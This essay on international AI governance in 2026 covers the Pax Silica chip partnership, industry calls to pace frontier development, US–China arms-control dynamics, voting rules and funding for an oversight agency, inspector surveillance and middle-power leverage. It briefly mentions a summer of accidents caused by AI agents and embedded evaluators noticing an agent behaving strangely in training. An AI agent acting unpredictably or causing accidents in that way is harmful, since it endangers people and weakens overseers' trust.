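Richer countries also worry about access to American models. The United States leads a partnership called Pax Silica to secure supplies of chips and minerals, and in June it grew to 24 signatories, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands. Many of them wanted reassurance that they could keep using American models, after Washington had held up one of Anthropic's. Pax Silica may prove more useful for oversight than its founders intended, because it plans to test a system in Panama that speeds up chip shipments by recording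 where they come from. With some changes, the same records could be used in an international chip register.

Few of these governments have chosen a side. Kazakhstan has joined WAICO and Pax Silica and signed the September call for control of frontier AI. Kenya and South Africa signed both the call and the WAICO agreement. Joining more than one initiative makes sense for a country that needs chips, training and some protection from accidents caused by others, and can't be sure who will provide them.

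### What do the companies and their staff ask for?

In July 2026, people working at AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, took up the phrase in his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators would be embedded in the companies, the industry would coordinate how fast it advances, and countries would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, and Elon Musk endorsed the essay.

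An evaluator who works alongside the researchers could see much more than one who receives a finished model a few weeks before release. They might notice that an agent behaved strangely in training, or that managers cut a test short. Whether a foreign government could rely on the evaluator depends mainly on who pays their salary, who can end their contract, and whether they may publish unfavorable findings without permission.

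Competition law normally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, whatever their reasons, so companies would need an exemption or a government order to take the second step. The FTC's chairman, who is in charge of much of that law, sits on the Super Intelligence Force. The third step needs governments, and Trump's response was discouraging. Two days after the essay appeared, a New York Times article that Rendall and colleagues cite reported his view that a smart president is all it takes to rein in AI.

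Other executives oppose a coordinated slowdown. The heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed, according to The Brussels Times. Rendall and colleagues quote Meta's Mark Zuckerberg arguing for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". In September he pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, implying that a company can be careful without an industry-wide rule. He also supports the accord's layers of audits as a way to build public confidence, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

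Zuckerberg is right that one company can delay one model, but a company that does so repeatedly will lose customers to the others. Coordination is supposed to solve this problem. Jensen Huang's position is easier to explain by his business, since a slowdown would leave Nvidia with unsold chips. Amodei and Altman have interests too, because a slower race would suit companies that are already in front, and those companies can meet strict requirements more easily than a start-up can. These interests don't show that anyone's argument is wrong, but they are a good reason not to let any of these executives write the rules alone.

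### Can rivals agree while the race is close?

Some argue that rivals agree to limit arms once both see the danger and each can check the other's compliance. The Cuban missile crisis frightened the United States and the Soviet Union, and within a year they had banned the nuclear tests they could detect from a distance. Others argue that AI is different because the lead is narrow and valuable, so each side sees any proposed limit as a trap.

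Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China, both countries agree to stop, and inspectors would need three months to discover a secret Chinese programme. A breach would cut the American lead to three months, which Washington might tolerate. If the lead were only two months, the same breach would put China a month ahead before anyone noticed. China would worry that if it kept its word, it would stay behind for as long as the agreement lasted.

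The events of 2026 give the first account some support. After the alarm over Mythos and a summer of accidents with AI agents, the two governments promised each other an incident channel. But neither has agreed to limit its models or let the other check anything. The accidents frightened specialists but killed no one, and the equipment for checking isn't ready, so the account's two conditions arguably haven't been met yet.

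On limits to development, the year's events fit the second account better. Clayton dismissed a pause the day after the accord, despite that summer's accidents, citing foreign competition. On 19 November, while Trump and Xi were meeting in Shenzhen, a new American rule restricting Chinese access to chips took effect. That timing illustrates why Chinese officials suspect a trap.

Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead, and each might feel that it is falling behind. They also argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If that is right, the United States could create the competitor it fears by rushing ahead. Some specialists at the July meeting thought China's leaders would take catastrophic risk seriously only when they saw evidence of AGI,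 while others thought the latest American models had already begun to change the leaders' minds.

A narrow lead may also make agreement easier, because a freeze would leave no country far behind. The Baruch Plan failed when only one country had the bomb, and the first agreement to limit long-range missiles came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. But nuclear arsenals take years to build, so each side could expect the balance to last through the negotiations, while in AI a single model release can upset it.

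I find the second account more convincing as a description of 2026 and much less convincing as a forecast. It would look wrong if a serious accident happened when good verification tools were available and the two governments then agreed to a limit, and right if they still refused.

### How should an oversight body vote?

Even if the great powers agreed to inspections, someone would have to decide which models were dangerous and whom to inspect. Who makes those decisions would depend largely on the voting rule. The table compares four rules, two of which allocate votes by AI computing power. Those two would give the United States about 75% of the votes, China about 15% and everyone else 10%.

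| Voting rule | Who can pass a decision | Who can block one alone |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per country, simple majority | 97 of 193 countries, possibly none with frontier AI | Nobody |
| Votes in proportion to computing power, simple majority | The United States alone | The United States |
| The same votes, with more than 85% required | The United States and China together | Either of them |
| Majorities of both frontier and other countries | Most of each group | Nobody, unless the frontier group has only two members |

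The great powers would reject the first rule, and every country except the United States would reject the second. The International Monetary Fund uses a rule similar to the third for its most important decisions, which need 85% of the votes. The United States has about 16.5%, so it can block those decisions on its own.

The Montreal Protocol offers a precedent for the last rule. When its members vote to tighten controls on a chemical, they need two-thirds of all votes, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest. An AI agency could use the same rule, with countries that have frontier developers as one group and all other countries as the second. If the first group consisted only of the United States and China, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto. Adding France, Canada and South Korea to that group would remove the vetoes but make the United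 States and China less likely to join. I doubt any voting formula avoids this choice. The agency could limit the harm from vetoes by requiring votes for new rules but not for routine inspections.

Countries can control an agency through its funding as well as through formal votes. In 2002 the United States wanted to remove José Bustani, the Brazilian head of the chemical weapons inspectorate (OPCW), accusing him of mismanagement. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the treaty, which might have complicated the case for war. The United States paid 22% of the organisation's budget and made clear that it might withhold its contribution. Members voted him out by 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later found the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he didn't get the job back. An AI agency whose director could be removed this way would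 hesitate to report an American company. It could protect itself somewhat with an endowment, a single fixed term for the director and a high bar for dismissal.

### Companies, spies and cartels

The companies would have other ways to influence an overseer. They know the technology best, employ most of the experts, and already sit on some of the new international bodies. In July the UN's telecommunications agency launched a commission of about 44 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google. Its priority is getting 2.2 billion people online, so the executives' presence does little harm. But if a similar commission set compute thresholds, Huang would help decide how many of Nvidia's chips people could use.

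National oversight has the same weakness. One member of the Super Intelligence Force, Scott Kupor, was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. A body that banned everyone with industry experience would be incompetent. A better safeguard is for the agency to assign auditors and pay them from a common fund, financed by a levy on the companies, so that no company chooses its own. Staff could also be required to wait a year or two before working for a company they had examined. The agency should publish its reasons both when it clears a model and when it objects, leaving out only dangerous details. This would be easier if companies separated what they tell the public from what they tell evaluators, as participants in the July meeting suggested.

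An AI inspectorate would also need unusual powers to watch people. Depending on the plan, it might record who rents large amounts of compute, question engineers or track where researchers work. Governments would want to use that information for other purposes, as has happened with weapons inspections. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the reports badly damaged the inspectorate. That December the UN replaced it with one whose inspectors were UN employees rather than officials on loan from governments.

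An AI agency should start with that rule. It should also collect as little information as it can, delete records on a schedule, and bar inspectors from passing those records to intelligence services or the police, except as evidence of a breach. The sealed computers and fingerprints described earlier would help, because inspectors can't leak information they never see. They don't help much with interviews or lists of researchers, which is one reason I would leave those powers out of a first agreement.

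The last worry is that oversight might give the countries that run it an unfair advantage. Suppose the United States and China agreed that nobody may train a model above a certain size without a licence, and that they would issue the licences. This might prevent a catastrophe, but it would also protect both countries' companies from future competitors, and other governments couldn't easily tell which purpose mattered more. Countries without nuclear weapons have made a similar complaint about the NPT for decades.

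They once had leverage over that treaty, because it would expire after 25 years unless its members extended it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, in return for disarmament promises that the nuclear powers have mostly not kept. An AI agreement that had to be renewed every five or ten years would give outsiders a regular chance to demand better terms. But a country that was behind could time its breakout for the expiry date, so at least the inspections should continue while members negotiate.

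### What could other countries do by themselves?

A coalition without the United States and China would cover at most about a tenth of the world's large AI computing, so a cap on training among its members would achieve almost nothing. But members could require any company that sells to them to report accidents and accept testing, wherever it trained its models. They could recognise each other's tests, so that a company didn't have to repeat them in 20 countries. They could also pay for verification research, which needs far less money than a frontier model and which the United States and China might later use. Engineers from Singapore or Switzerland could build equipment that the two countries would not accept from each other.

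The coalition would also have some leverage over the supply of chips, since ASML's machines come from the Netherlands and much of the most advanced memory comes from South Korea. It couldn't use this leverage freely, because ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives Washington its own control over many of the sales, and South Korea depends on American troops for its defence. A threat to cut off the United States would not be believable, but the coalition might credibly ask for a seat on an inspection body in return for continued cooperation.

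The 1997 landmine treaty is a partly encouraging precedent. A group of middle-sized countries led by Canada negotiated it in about a year without the United States, Russia or China, none of which has joined. More than 160 countries did join, and they have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. But after Russia invaded Ukraine, five members that border Russia or its ally Belarus decided they needed mines again. One of them was Finland, whose president launched the September call on AI, and its withdrawal took effect in January 2026. Countries should be less likely to abandon rules on AI testing and accident reports, because following them doesn't mean giving up a weapon that a neighbour still has.
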